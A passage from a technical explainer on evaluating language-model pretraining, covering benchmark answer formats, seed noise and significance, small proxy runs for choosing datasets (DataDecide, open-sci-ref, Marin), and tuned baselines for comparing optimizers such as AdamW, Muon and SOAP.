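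In the cloze format, the length correction also matters. Gu's group compared four options on 15 models: no correction, dividing the answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, dividing it by its number of characters, and subtracting the answer's log-probability when the model isn't shown the question. On HellaSwag, dividing by characters gave the best score for all 15 models. On OpenBookQA, which has elementary science questions, subtracting the log-probability without the question was best for all 15. That correction helps when the right answer contains an unusual phrase, such as "whirlpool bath" for "bathtub", that has a low probability whatever the question.

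The answer format usually has the largest effect. In Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, the same models scored as follows on ARC-Challenge without solved examples:

| Model | Cloze format (%) | Lettered options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5 | 42.8 |
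| Mistral 7B | 50.1 | 72.4 |

Question format can change both a model's score and its gap to another model. Falcon trails Llama 2 by 3 points in one format and 17 in the other. GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile, scores 72.4% on the easier ARC questions in the cloze format and 26.5% with lettered options. Biderman and colleagues remark that if lettered options had been standard at the model's release, they might have concluded that the Pile was garbage.

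Models tend to pick up the lettered format suddenly. Gu's group found that a version of OLMo 7B stayed at chance on lettered MMLU until about 400 billion training tokens and then improved quickly. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports the same jump in a 13B model at about 800 billion. Most of the open-sci-ref runs stop at 300 billion tokens, so the cloze format is the safer choice for runs of that length.

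Madaan's group also trained ten 7B models on 210 billion tokens each. After training, the models averaged 25.9% on MMLU with lettered options, about the same as guessing, and 37.5% on a cloze version. Cloze scores rose steadily during training, while lettered scores moved up and down without a clear trend. Across 70 models, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92, so cloze results are a reasonable guide to how a model will rank once it can use the letters. Cloze results are less useful for strong models. Llama 3 70B, for example, scores 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with lettered options but 69.0% in the cloze format.

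### The LM Evaluation Harness and OLMES

Evaluators can keep these settings constant by using a shared protocol. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness is software for running almost any benchmark on almost any model. A configuration file for each task fixes the questions, prompt, number of solved examples and scoring rule. The harness then has the model compute the probability of a given answer or a longer text, or generate a reply. Its developers base the default settings mainly on what people who train large models already do, and only then on the benchmark's official code.

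Users can change any of these settings, so to specify a score fully, a paper has to give the harness's software version and task configuration as well as its name. Nezhurina and colleagues ran the open-sci-ref evaluations in the harness, giving the models no solved examples on four tasks, five on MMLU and ten on the other six. They used length-corrected accuracy on five of the 11 tasks.

OLMES, from Ai2, leaves the user much less to decide. It covers ten multiple-choice tasks and fixes the prompt, the length correction and five hand-picked examples for each. Evaluators use a fixed sample of 1,000 questions from any task with more than 1,500, except MMLU, where they use every question. They test each model in both answer formats and report the higher score.

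Reporting the higher score makes sense for finished models of very different strength, but it is risky when comparing recipes. If only one of two similar runs has learned to use lettered options, the evaluators will score the two runs in different formats, and the gap between their scores will partly reflect that skill. Magnusson and colleagues avoided this in DataDecide by scoring every model in the cloze format. They also used all the questions, which reduces noise.

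Scores from the two protocols are not interchangeable. OLMES gives MMLU's 57 subjects equal weight, and Gu's group says this choice makes little difference. Biderman's group thinks every question should count equally, and reports that the choice of weighting changes scores by several points.

### Dropping one task at a time

An average over tasks can depend heavily on a single task. Nezhurina's group checked for this in the 1.7B models trained on 300 billion tokens. They left out each of the 11 tasks in turn and ranked the nine datasets again by the average of the other ten.

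| Rank on all 11 tasks | Dataset | Ranks with one task removed | 11-task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | DCLM | 2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | FineWeb-Edu | 3–4 | 0.57 |
| 4 | MixtureVitae | 3–7 | 0.56 |
| 5 | HPLT 2.0 | 4–5 | 0.56 |
| 6 | SlimPajama | 5–6 | 0.55 |
| 7 | Pile | 6–7 | 0.54 |
| 8 | Comma-0.1 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 9 | CommonCorpus | 9 | 0.47 |

Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM stay first and second whichever one of the 11 tasks is left out. MixtureVitae falls from fourth to seventh without CommonSenseQA, on which it scores 0.49 and FineWeb-Edu scores 0.21. Over all 11 tasks, MixtureVitae averages 0.560 and FineWeb-Edu 0.566. Without CommonSenseQA, the averages are 0.567 and 0.602, so the gap grows from 0.006 to 0.035.

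The same arithmetic explains how the Pile can overtake MixtureVitae. A dataset that averages 0.54 over all 11 tasks and scores at chance (0.20) on CommonSenseQA must average 0.574 on the other ten.

Nezhurina's group attributes MixtureVitae's advantage on CommonSenseQA and MMLU to the instructions and worked reasoning in its training text. In the harness, both tasks list lettered options and require a letter as the answer. Ordinary web pages seldom contain such questions, so a model trained only on them may have learned the answer but fail to connect it with the right letter. Text that resembles instructions or exam questions can teach that connection early. Nemotron-CC-HQ, whose synthetic text includes similar material, is the other dataset whose models score well on MMLU at this size.

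The reasoning material may also have taught MixtureVitae's model facts that the tasks test. Scoring both tasks in the cloze format would help separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, high scores on these tasks are weak evidence that a dataset teaches more knowledge. The distinction matters less to a developer who plans to train the model on instructions later, since that stage can teach the format.

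Removing one task at a time can also hide that an average depends heavily on two tasks. Without MMLU, MixtureVitae falls only to fifth, because CommonSenseQA still raises its average. With both tasks removed, FineWeb-Edu leads MixtureVitae by 0.64 to 0.59 on the average of the remaining nine.

### How much runs differ by chance

The leave-one-task-out check uses the same trained models every time, so it cannot show whether retraining them would change their ranking. Van der Wal and colleagues built PolyPythias, which has ten seeds at each of five model sizes, to measure that variation.

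Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, but individual answers varied. Van der Wal's group compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For models that differed only in seed, kappa settled at about 0.5. Two runs of the same recipe can therefore score similarly while getting different questions right.

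The exceptions were two of the ten 410M runs, whose loss spiked during training and whose accuracy dropped suddenly. If a fifth of runs failed like that, a comparison between two single runs would include at least one failure 36% of the time. Ten runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and newer recipes with stabilising features such as QK-Norm are probably less likely to fail. Anyone comparing single runs should look for spikes in both loss curves. Van der Wal's group could also identify failing runs from parameter statistics, but reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much compute.

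The ten 7B models that Madaan's group trained show how much the noise differs between tasks. These are the standard deviations between seeds, averaged over training:

| Task | Questions | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 0.22 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.41 |
| MMLU, lettered | 14,042 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 |

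The seeds changed only the starting weights, so these figures probably understate the variation between runs that also differ in data order. One of the 11 open-sci-ref tasks is COPA, a small test of cause and effect whose score can easily move by 2 points between seeds. Removing it lifts MixtureVitae from fourth to third.

The standard errors that the harness prints by default measure how much the score might change with a different sample of questions. Madaan and colleagues put the 95% interval for ARC-Challenge at about 2.7 points either side of the score, much wider than the variation between seeds. Some of that uncertainty cancels when comparing two models on the same questions. A small standard error from the harness doesn't show that a second training run would score the same.

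Soft metrics, such as the probability that a model gives the right answer, can reduce the noise. Madaan's group divided each metric's average by its standard deviation between seeds and got 382 for the soft metric on ARC-Challenge, against 46 for accuracy. These ratios exaggerate the benefit, because a model that guesses already averages 0.25 on the soft metric. After subtracting the guessing score, the ratios are about 26 and 17. On HellaSwag, the same correction puts accuracy ahead, at about 390 against 230 for the soft metric. Soft metrics therefore seem most useful on tasks where accuracy is still low or there are few questions. DataDecide tests them on actual choices between datasets.

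### How large a gap has to be

Magnusson's group found that, at 1B parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was up to 2 points for some datasets on most tasks. If each run's score on a task has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points, because their variances add. With three seeds for each recipe, the variance of each mean is a third as large, so the standard deviation of the difference between the means falls to √(4/3 + 4/3) = 1.6 points.

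| Seeds per recipe | Standard deviation of the difference | Gap that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The last column assumes that the researcher already knows the noise is 2 points. A researcher who has to estimate the noise from the same three seeds per recipe needs a gap of about 4.5 points to pass the test. A gap of 1 point would need about 31 seeds per recipe to pass.

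Suites without repeated seeds often show gaps of 0.01, or 1 point, which mean very little on a single task at this level of noise. An average over tasks may be less noisy. If the noise on the 11 open-sci-ref tasks were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of 2/√11 = 0.6 points, and a gap between two single runs would need to exceed about 1.7 points. If a bad seed lowered every task together, averaging would not reduce the noise, and the threshold would stay at 5.5 points. The actual threshold is probably between these two values, since the failed PolyPythias runs did badly on several tasks at once.

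By this standard, the gap of 0.6 points between FineWeb-Edu and MixtureVitae could easily be noise. DCLM's lead of about 2 points over FineWeb-Edu passes the lower threshold but not the higher one. Nemotron-CC-HQ leads DCLM by 5 points, which is far above the lower threshold but just short of the higher one, so chance is unlikely to explain this gap unless scores on all the tasks are almost perfectly correlated. The ranking of the six established web and mixed datasets is much the same at all four model sizes. Each size is a separate set of training runs, so this agreement partly substitutes for repeated seeds.

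The 2-point figure is the upper end of what Magnusson's group saw. If the noise were 0.5 points per task and independent between tasks, a 1-point gap in the average would clearly exceed the noise. It would take a few repeated runs to tell which case applies to open-sci-ref.

Noise in the score makes the compute multiplier noisy too. DCLM's average rises by 5 points when it trains on a trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, so each extra point takes about 1.27 times as much compute. An error of 2.8 points in the score gap would therefore change the multiplier by a factor of about two.

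### Sweeping learning rates instead of seeds

Repeated seeds make a comparison more precise, but they do not make it fair. If the learning rate suits the new method and not the baseline, ten seeds will confirm the same misleading gap. A researcher who can afford only a few runs may do better to train each recipe once at several learning rates, with a new seed each time. These invented losses show why:

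| Peak learning rate | Baseline | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.74 | 2.68 | 0.06 |
| 0.002 | 2.68 | 2.65 | 0.03 |
| 0.004 | 2.66 | 2.67 | −0.01 |
| 0.008 | 2.70 | 2.76 | −0.06 |

At a learning rate of 0.002, the new method's gain is 0.03. The gain falls to 0.01 when each method's best result is compared, so most of the apparent gain comes from the new method working best at a lower learning rate. If the new method had won by a similar margin at every learning rate, the runs together would have been stronger evidence of a gain, much as repeated seeds are.

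The sweep also gives a rough estimate of the noise. Loss normally changes smoothly with the logarithm of the learning rate, so the researcher can fit a curve through the points and see how far they scatter around it. Four or five runs give only a crude estimate, and runs at the highest learning rates may become unstable and distort the fit. The method works better with loss than with accuracy, which is often too noisy in small models for a curve to fit well.

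Both recipes need the same number of runs. The best of five runs that differ only by noise beats their average by about 1.16 standard deviations, or 2.3 points if the standard deviation is 2 points. If a new method is run five times and the baseline once, the new method's best run can therefore score more than 2 points higher with no real advantage.

For the 0.4B open-sci-ref model at 50 billion tokens, training two recipes at four learning rates each would take about 2,500 GPU-hours, against 1,900 for three seeds of each recipe at one learning rate. A group with more compute can run the sweep, then repeat only each recipe's best setting with new seeds. The final comparison should use these repeated runs instead of each recipe's best run from the sweep, because picking the best run partly selects for luck.

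## Testing a new dataset: when small runs pick the right one

Repeated seeds and learning-rate sweeps show which dataset is better at the model size a researcher tested. Researchers usually want to know which dataset will be better for a much larger model that they can train only once. They commonly use proxy runs, in which they train a small model on each candidate dataset, and assume that the ranking will hold at the larger size. Checking this assumption means training the large model on every candidate, including those that did badly in the proxy runs, and hardly anyone has the compute for that. Without this check, a developer doesn't learn whether a rejected dataset would have produced a better model.

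### DataDecide and decision accuracy

Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to supply the missing runs. They trained a model for every combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes and three seeds, 1,050 in all. They planned about 100 tokens per parameter at every size, so the 4M model trained on 0.4 billion tokens and the 1B model on 100 billion. The 1B models are the target, so the correct winner between any two datasets is the one whose three 1B runs have the higher average accuracy on the ten OLMES tasks.

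Many of the 25 datasets are variations on one another. Dolma 1.7, Ai2's mixture of web pages and other sources, appears in full and in four reduced versions: one without code, one without code or mathematics, one without Reddit, and one without Flan, a collection of instructions. DCLM-baseline appears with several stricter quality filters and in three blends with Dolma. Data teams often have to choose between variations like these, which is harder than choosing between unrelated datasets because the candidates share much of their text.

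To measure how well a proxy ranks the datasets, Magnusson's group use decision accuracy, the share of pairs for which the proxy picks the right winner:

decision accuracy = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)]

P is the set of all pairs of datasets, y is a dataset's score at the target size, and ŷ is its score in the proxy run. The bracket counts 1 if both differences have the same sign and 0 if they don't. Guessing gets about 50%. Here is an invented example:

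| Dataset | Proxy score | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Z | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The proxy correctly ranks X and Y above Z but wrongly ranks Y above X, so its decision accuracy is two out of three pairs, or 67%. A developer who trusted it would choose Y and lose 0.02. A proxy that ranked X first but swapped Y and Z would also score 67%, but the developer would lose nothing. Decision accuracy measures the whole ranking, so someone who only needs the best dataset should also check how much a wrong choice would lose.

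### What a 150M model can predict

Ranking the 25 datasets by the scores of the 150M models correctly predicts which dataset in a pair does better at 1B for about 240 of the 300 pairs, or 80%. Each 150M run uses about 2% of the compute of a 1B run. Some of the other 60 pairs are probably near-ties, where even the three 1B runs may have put the wrong dataset ahead by chance.

Decision accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used for the proxy. An unfinished run of a larger model predicts as well as a finished run of a smaller model that used the same compute. Unfinished runs score lower, but this matters less for ranking datasets because it affects all of them at the same point in the same schedule.

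A more elaborate method trains models of several sizes on each dataset, fits a scaling law to the results, and compares the extrapolated scores. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions. Their default fits loss as L(C) = A/C^α + E, where C is training compute, then fits an S-shaped curve that maps loss to accuracy. Bhagia's group used a very similar method with the OLMo ladder. None of the eight versions did better than ranking the datasets at a single model size with the same total compute.

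Part of the reason is that extrapolation magnifies noise. Suppose a researcher tests a dataset by training two models, one with ten times the compute of the other, and each score has a standard deviation of 1 point. Extending a straight line through the two scores by another tenfold step predicts a score of 2y₂ − y₁, which has a standard deviation of √(4 + 1), or about 2.2 points. Using the larger model's score alone keeps the noise at 1 point. Extrapolating helps only if the fitted slope adds enough information to outweigh the extra noise, and for similar datasets it often doesn't.

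The best of the eight versions predicted the accuracy of the 1B models with an average error of 2.6 points when fitted to all the smaller models. But one run at each of the 13 smaller sizes takes about 79% as much compute as the 1B run being predicted. A version with separate terms for model size and tokens was off by 65 points, probably because every model in DataDecide has roughly the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so the two effects can't be separated.

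### Crossing curves

Running more seeds makes a ranking at one model size more precise, but it can't correct for datasets that change order at larger sizes. If one dataset leads at 150M and another overtakes it before 1B, the 150M ranking is wrong about that pair, however precise the measurement. If a tenth of the pairs change order like this, decision accuracy can't exceed 90%.

The 80% result suggests that true crossings affect at most about a fifth of the pairs, since noise must cause some of the errors. Still, Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves cross in their data and found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. A scaling law can in principle predict a crossing, so a better method of fitting scaling laws could still beat the simple ranking. Others can test such methods on DataDecide's released models without training anything. With the same models, someone with a new dataset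 can rank it among the 25 by training only small models on it.

### Tasks and soft metrics

The compute needed for a good ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. ARC-Easy, the easier half of the ARC science questions, ranks datasets reliably with a hundred-thousandth of the compute. HellaSwag, SocialIQA (questions about social situations) and WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) need far more. Accuracy on these three gives no useful ranking until the proxy passes some threshold of compute, after which the ranking steadily improves. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, is close to useless at this scale, and ranks datasets better than chance only when the proxies are checkpoints of the 1B runs themselves.

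Magnusson's group traces these differences to two quantities: how much a task's scores vary between seeds, and how much they differ between datasets. If two datasets truly differ by 2 points and the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, a single run of each ranks them correctly about 92% of the time. If they differ by 1 point and the standard deviation is 2 points, the ranking is correct 64% of the time. MMLU is predictable because its scores vary little between seeds, and ARC-Easy because its scores differ widely between datasets.

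Soft metrics can improve either quantity. The simplest is the probability of the right answer, adjusted for its length. In small models, it ranks datasets at least as well as accuracy on most tasks, and better on five of the ten. Using soft metrics, Magnusson and colleagues ranked over 80% of dataset pairs correctly on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag with 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly what the 10M model uses. The advantage disappears as the proxy approaches the target size. Over the last tenfold increase in compute, accuracy usually becomes the better predictor, and the soft metric sometimes gets worse.

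Adding up the probabilities of all the answers, wrong ones included, works about as well as using the right answer's probability alone. Magnusson's group suggest that a high total shows that the model has seen text from the task's subject, since the wrong answers usually come from the same subject. So the soft metric may partly measure how closely a dataset resembles the benchmark, as well as what the model knows. This can help rank datasets when the models are too small to answer the questions, but it is a poor way to judge a finished model.

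Scoring small models by the probability they assign to a correct program, rather than by accuracy, helps most on code tasks. On HumanEval and MBPP, which test writing short programs, small models solve so few problems that their accuracy ranks datasets no better than guessing. Switching to probability raises decision accuracy to about 80%, even though the target is still the accuracy of the 1B models.

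The same change has no effect on decision accuracy for two mathematics benchmarks unless the 1B models are also ranked by the soft metric, which raises it above 80%. This suggests that the target is the problem, because the 1B models probably solve too few mathematics problems for accuracy to rank them. Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether changing the target is legitimate. It would be if the probability a 1B model assigns to a correct solution predicts how many problems a larger model will solve, but DataDecide has no larger models to test this.

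All these results come from one ratio of tokens to parameters, and the target model has only 1B parameters. An 80% success rate from 150M to 1B doesn't guarantee the same rate from 1B to 50B.

### Rankings across sizes in open-sci-ref

The open-sci-ref runs provide a separate check, with fewer datasets that differ more from one another. Nezhurina and colleagues ranked the datasets at each of four model sizes, with every model trained on 300 billion tokens. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation over the six pairs of sizes was 0.94 for the six established datasets and 0.86 when they added MixtureVitae and Comma-0.1. They left out CommonCorpus because it has no result at the 0.4B size.

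With so few datasets, the correlations can be converted into pairs. A correlation of 0.943 among six datasets means that two neighbours have swapped places, which is one wrong pair in 15. This table treats each of the smaller models as a proxy for the 1.7B model:

| Proxy size | Compute relative to 1.7B | Correlation, six datasets | Pairs right | Correlation, eight datasets | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
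| 0.13B | 8% | 0.943 | 14 of 15 | 0.738 | 23 of 28 |
| 0.4B | 23% | 0.886 | 13 of 15 | 0.810 | 23 of 28 |
| 1.3B | 77% | 1.000 | 15 of 15 | 0.976 | 27 of 28 |

The 0.13B model has a decision accuracy of 82% on the eight datasets, close to the DataDecide figure, and 93% on the six established ones. The 0.4B model uses three times as much compute and gets no more pairs right. Each run has only one seed, so datasets with adjacent ranks may swap places by chance, and the difference between 14 and 13 correct pairs is not meaningful.

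Li and colleagues had made a similar check on their own filters for DCLM. They found that rankings at their smaller competition scales agreed closely with those at 7B, so they felt able to develop the dataset mostly with small runs. One limit of the check, which Magnusson and colleagues point out, is that Li's group did not search over several recipes at their largest scale. Another is that the filters all select from the same pool of web pages, so the resulting datasets resemble each other much more than FineWeb-Edu resembles a collection of synthetic reasoning problems.

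### Why MixtureVitae climbs

Four of the five pairs that the 0.13B models get wrong involve MixtureVitae. It ranks eighth of nine at 0.13B, seventh at 0.4B, fifth at 1.3B and fourth at 1.7B, overtaking Comma-0.1, the Pile, SlimPajama and HPLT 2.0.

Raw web pages make up only about 8% of MixtureVitae's 422 billion tokens, while reasoning and instruction text makes up about 42%. Developers normally save much of that reasoning and instruction text for a later training stage. According to the project's own page, Aurora-LM's *MixtureVitae*, the web portion includes a filtered subset of Nemotron-CC, the collection behind the strongest dataset in the suite.

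The test format is one possible explanation. A 0.13B model may be too small to learn the lettered format from exam-like text, so that text would not raise MixtureVitae's score at 0.13B but would raise it considerably at 1.7B. Without CommonSenseQA, MixtureVitae falls to seventh at 1.7B, the same place it held at 0.4B, which supports this explanation.

Another possible explanation is that a 0.13B model is too small to learn much from worked mathematics and code, and training on them leaves fewer tokens for the ordinary prose that most of the benchmarks test. The data would then really be worth more to larger models, which may account for part of the climb. MixtureVitae trails Comma-0.1 at 0.13B, but at 1.7B it leads by about 0.03 even on the nine tasks that don't use lettered options. One seed per run isn't enough to confirm a gap that small. Cloze scores at all four sizes would help to show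 how much of the climb comes from the format.

A single small run would have led to a bad choice for a developer who wants permissively licensed text and is deciding between MixtureVitae and Comma-0.1. Comma-0.1 scores higher at 0.13B, but at 1.7B it averages 0.50, against 0.56 for MixtureVitae.

### Very low learning rates

Every test so far uses the same training settings for all the datasets at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, citing DataDecide as an example. Developers tune the learning rate and other settings for their chosen dataset before starting a large run, so Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that the best dataset is the one that gives the best large model when the settings are tuned for each dataset.

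Comparing two datasets at one fixed setting can be fragile because the better dataset can change with the learning rate. At one ordinary learning rate, a 125M model does better on DCLM than on a version with more repeated text removed. At a slightly higher one, it does better on the second version, both in validation loss and on the average of five benchmarks. Each result uses three seeds.

This finding can be right even though Porian's group found that settings tuned on one web dataset also worked on another. Two versions of DCLM differ so little in quality that a small mismatch in the learning rate is enough to reverse their ranking, even if their best learning rates are nearly the same.

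Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by looking at one training step. With learning rate η, a step changes the validation loss by approximately

Δℓ_val ≈ −η (∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ) + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ.

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient on the training data, ∇ℓ_val is the gradient on the validation text, and H describes how sharply the validation loss curves. The first term is large when a step that helps on the training text also helps on the validation text. The second is a penalty from the curvature. Because it grows with η², it can outweigh the first term at ordinary learning rates and change which dataset looks better. At a very low learning rate it almost vanishes, and the ranking depends on how well the training text matches the validation text.

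Their remedy is to train the proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than normal, around 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. They also prove a version of the claim for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network in which only the last layer learns. If the model is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as they would in an infinitely wide model.

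To test the remedy, they trained models with 70M to 1B parameters on 23 datasets, in more than 20,000 runs. Ten of the datasets are different mixtures of the Pile's sources, six mix higher- and lower-quality web text, four are versions of DCLM with different rules against repetition, and the other three are C4, DCLM and RefinedWeb. They tuned the large models separately for each dataset, then compared the resulting dataset rankings with those from three small models that use the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT designs.

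At standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75 for all three small models. At learning rates below 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92. If scores follow a bell curve, these correlations correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%, so the low learning rate removes nearly half of the errors. The proxies at standard learning rates are about as accurate as DataDecide's, but even the best of the few datasets they ranked highest could have a validation loss more than 0.25 above the true winner's.

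These results are a good reason to add a low-learning-rate run, but a weaker reason to rely on it alone. A model trained at a hundredth of the usual rate learns very little, so the resulting ranking of datasets mostly reflects how closely each one resembles the validation text. The main validation text is the Pile, and ten of the 23 datasets are rearrangements of the Pile, so resemblance should predict the result well here, whether or not it does elsewhere. The correlations also improved on most of the five benchmarks, so resemblance to the Pile can't fully explain the results. Still, the method needs testing on a collection like DataDecide's, with benchmark accuracy as the target.

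The right target also depends on how the results will be used. A fixed learning rate is correct by definition for a comparison under one shared recipe, like open-sci-ref's, but Wang's target is better for a team that will tune its final run.

### Marin's thousand proxy runs

Developers of large models usually have many data sources and need to decide how much of each to use, rather than choose one dataset out of nine. There are too many possible mixtures to rank one by one, so they fit a formula to the results of many proxy runs.

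*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin did this for its 535B model, starting with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. The team removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates, then another 13.7 billion tokens in documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark. The second step is essential for proxy runs, because a source that contains the test answers will look better than it is.

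An automatic method then sorted the remaining documents into 40 topics, and a quality scorer placed each document in one of five bands, using different thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. The topics and bands together make 200 buckets, and the next step is to decide how often to sample from each.

The team trained just over 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture of the buckets, and scored them on benchmarks. It then fitted a regression that predicts the scores from the 200 sampling weights and used the regression to guide the final mixture. Noise in a single run matters much less with this method than when comparing two whole datasets with one run each, because every run gives some information about every bucket it samples.

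A thousand runs for 200 buckets is about five runs per bucket. Ai2 reported in February 2026 that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources, and that a log-linear regression is a strong default for the formula. In its tests, proxy models above about 15M parameters ranked mixtures much as 1B models did, with a correlation above 0.89, but the correlation was only 0.73 for 1M-parameter models. Fifteen million parameters is a tenth of the size that gave 80% in DataDecide. Mixtures with very different proportions may be easier to rank than DataDecide's many similar datasets.

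The regression has risks that a direct comparison doesn't. It assumes that the effects of the buckets combine in a simple way, and the mixture it rates highest may be unlike any that the proxies trained on. Searching for the highest prediction also favours mixtures whose scores the formula overestimates, just as picking the best of several seeds favours lucky runs.

Marin trained only one 535B model, so it can't show that its mixture was the best choice. Hall reported two weeks into training that the loss was following the team's predictions. That supports the team's scaling laws but doesn't show how another mixture would have done. The mixture also changed during the run. Dial marks a data update and a later second phase on the chart of the training loss. The data from the proxy runs are public, however, so others can fit a different formula to them and see whether it recommends a different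 mixture.

### How many sizes to test

The number of model sizes to test should depend on how much the candidate datasets differ in kind. If they are the same web crawl filtered in different ways, one size is usually enough, and the remaining compute is better used for more seeds and a second, lower learning rate. If two datasets swap ranks when the learning rate changes, the researcher should treat them as tied. The small runs should use the number of tokens per parameter planned for the large model, since DataDecide tested only one ratio.

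If the candidate datasets differ in kind, as MixtureVitae differs from FineWeb-Edu, the researcher should test all of them at two sizes at least tenfold apart in compute. A smaller step can miss a trend. MixtureVitae rose only one place in the ranking between 0.13B and 0.4B, but three between 0.13B and 1.3B. The leading datasets, and any that rose between the first two sizes, are worth testing at a third size as close to the target as the budget allows.

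As an example, take nine candidate datasets for a 7B model, tested at DCLM's competition scales:

| Stage | Runs | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| All nine datasets at 412M, three seeds | 27 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ |
| All nine datasets at 1.4B, one seed | 9 | 2.2 × 10²¹ |
| Three finalists at 2.8B, one seed | 3 | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| Total | 39 | 5.5 × 10²¹ |

The total is slightly less than the compute of one 7B run on 138 billion tokens, while a direct comparison would take nine such runs. The saving depends on the target being much larger than the proxies. In open-sci-ref, training on a dataset at both 0.13B and 1.3B for 300 billion tokens takes about 5,900 GPU-hours, while training the 1.7B model directly takes 5,700, so the proxies aren't worth running when the target is 1.7B.

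## Testing a new optimizer

At each training step, the optimizer uses the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, to update the parameters. The gradient is noisy because each batch is a small sample of text. AdamW, the standard optimizer for about a decade, smooths the gradient with a running average called momentum. It then divides each average by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so parameters with steep and shallow slopes move by similar amounts. It also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

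AdamW updates each parameter separately, although most of a transformer's parameters belong to large matrices. Three newer optimizers update each matrix as a whole. Shampoo multiplies the gradient matrix on both sides by matrices built from recent gradients, which evens out the step sizes along different directions in the matrix. SOAP runs Adam using Shampoo's directions as axes. Muon splits the momentum matrix into directions and their strengths (M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths), then uses UVᵀ as the update so that all the strengths are equal. A few matrix multiplications approximate UVᵀ well enough.

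### Weak baselines

Researchers who propose an optimizer usually tune it carefully, but many take AdamW's settings from an older paper. One common source is the GPT-3 recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a 100M model. Eight of the ten published speedups the paper lists are also twofold, so a weak baseline could account for all of a typical claimed speedup.

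In another of their examples, they started tuning AdamW on a 300M model from reasonable settings, which gave a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warm-up to 2,000 steps and halving the batch lowered it to 3.263. Muon's best loss at that size and token budget was 3.224, so tuning AdamW reduced Muon's lead from about 0.07 to 0.04.

Giving both optimizers the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because their best settings differ. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron (another matrix optimizer), and 0.6 for Lion, which uses only the sign of each averaged gradient. Even a tuned baseline can be weak if something else in the training program is wrong. The developers of Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed twofold speedup, tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program did not fully shuffle the training data. This made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with shuffled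 data. In Wen and colleagues' set-up, Sophia had no significant speedup for models below 0.5B parameters.

Default settings in popular training software can also determine which optimizer performs better. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared SOAP and AdamW on a 583M-parameter model. SOAP's developers had used settings from a widely used codebase. Those settings stopped lowering the learning rate at 10% of its peak, used very little weight decay and added an extra penalty to the loss. When Semenov's group lowered the learning rate to 1% of its peak, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and dropped the penalty, AdamW beat SOAP.

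### Speedups over a tuned AdamW

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on Llama-style models of 130M, 300M, 520M and 1.2B parameters. They used a data mixture similar to OLMo 2's and trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, one to eight times the compute-optimal ratio.

They tuned in three stages. First, for each optimizer at six combinations of model size and token budget, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. For AdamW they covered eight settings, including the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size. Next, they identified the settings whose best values changed with scale, and tuned only those at six more combinations. Finally, they fitted a formula to the best values and used it to set up the 1.2B runs. As a check, they tuned AdamW fully at 1.2B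 on 20 tokens per parameter, and the formula's settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

These are the final losses on held-out C4 text:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | AdamW | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 20 | 3.529 | 3.464 | 3.487 |
| 130M | 160 | 3.262 | 3.240 | 3.240 |
| 300M | 20 | 3.264 | 3.224 | 5.437 |
| 300M | 160 | 3.043 | 3.032 | 3.030 |
| 520M | 20 | 3.110 | 3.073 | 3.079 |
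| 520M | 160 | 2.913 | 2.900 | 2.899 |

The SOAP run with a loss of 5.437 evidently failed.

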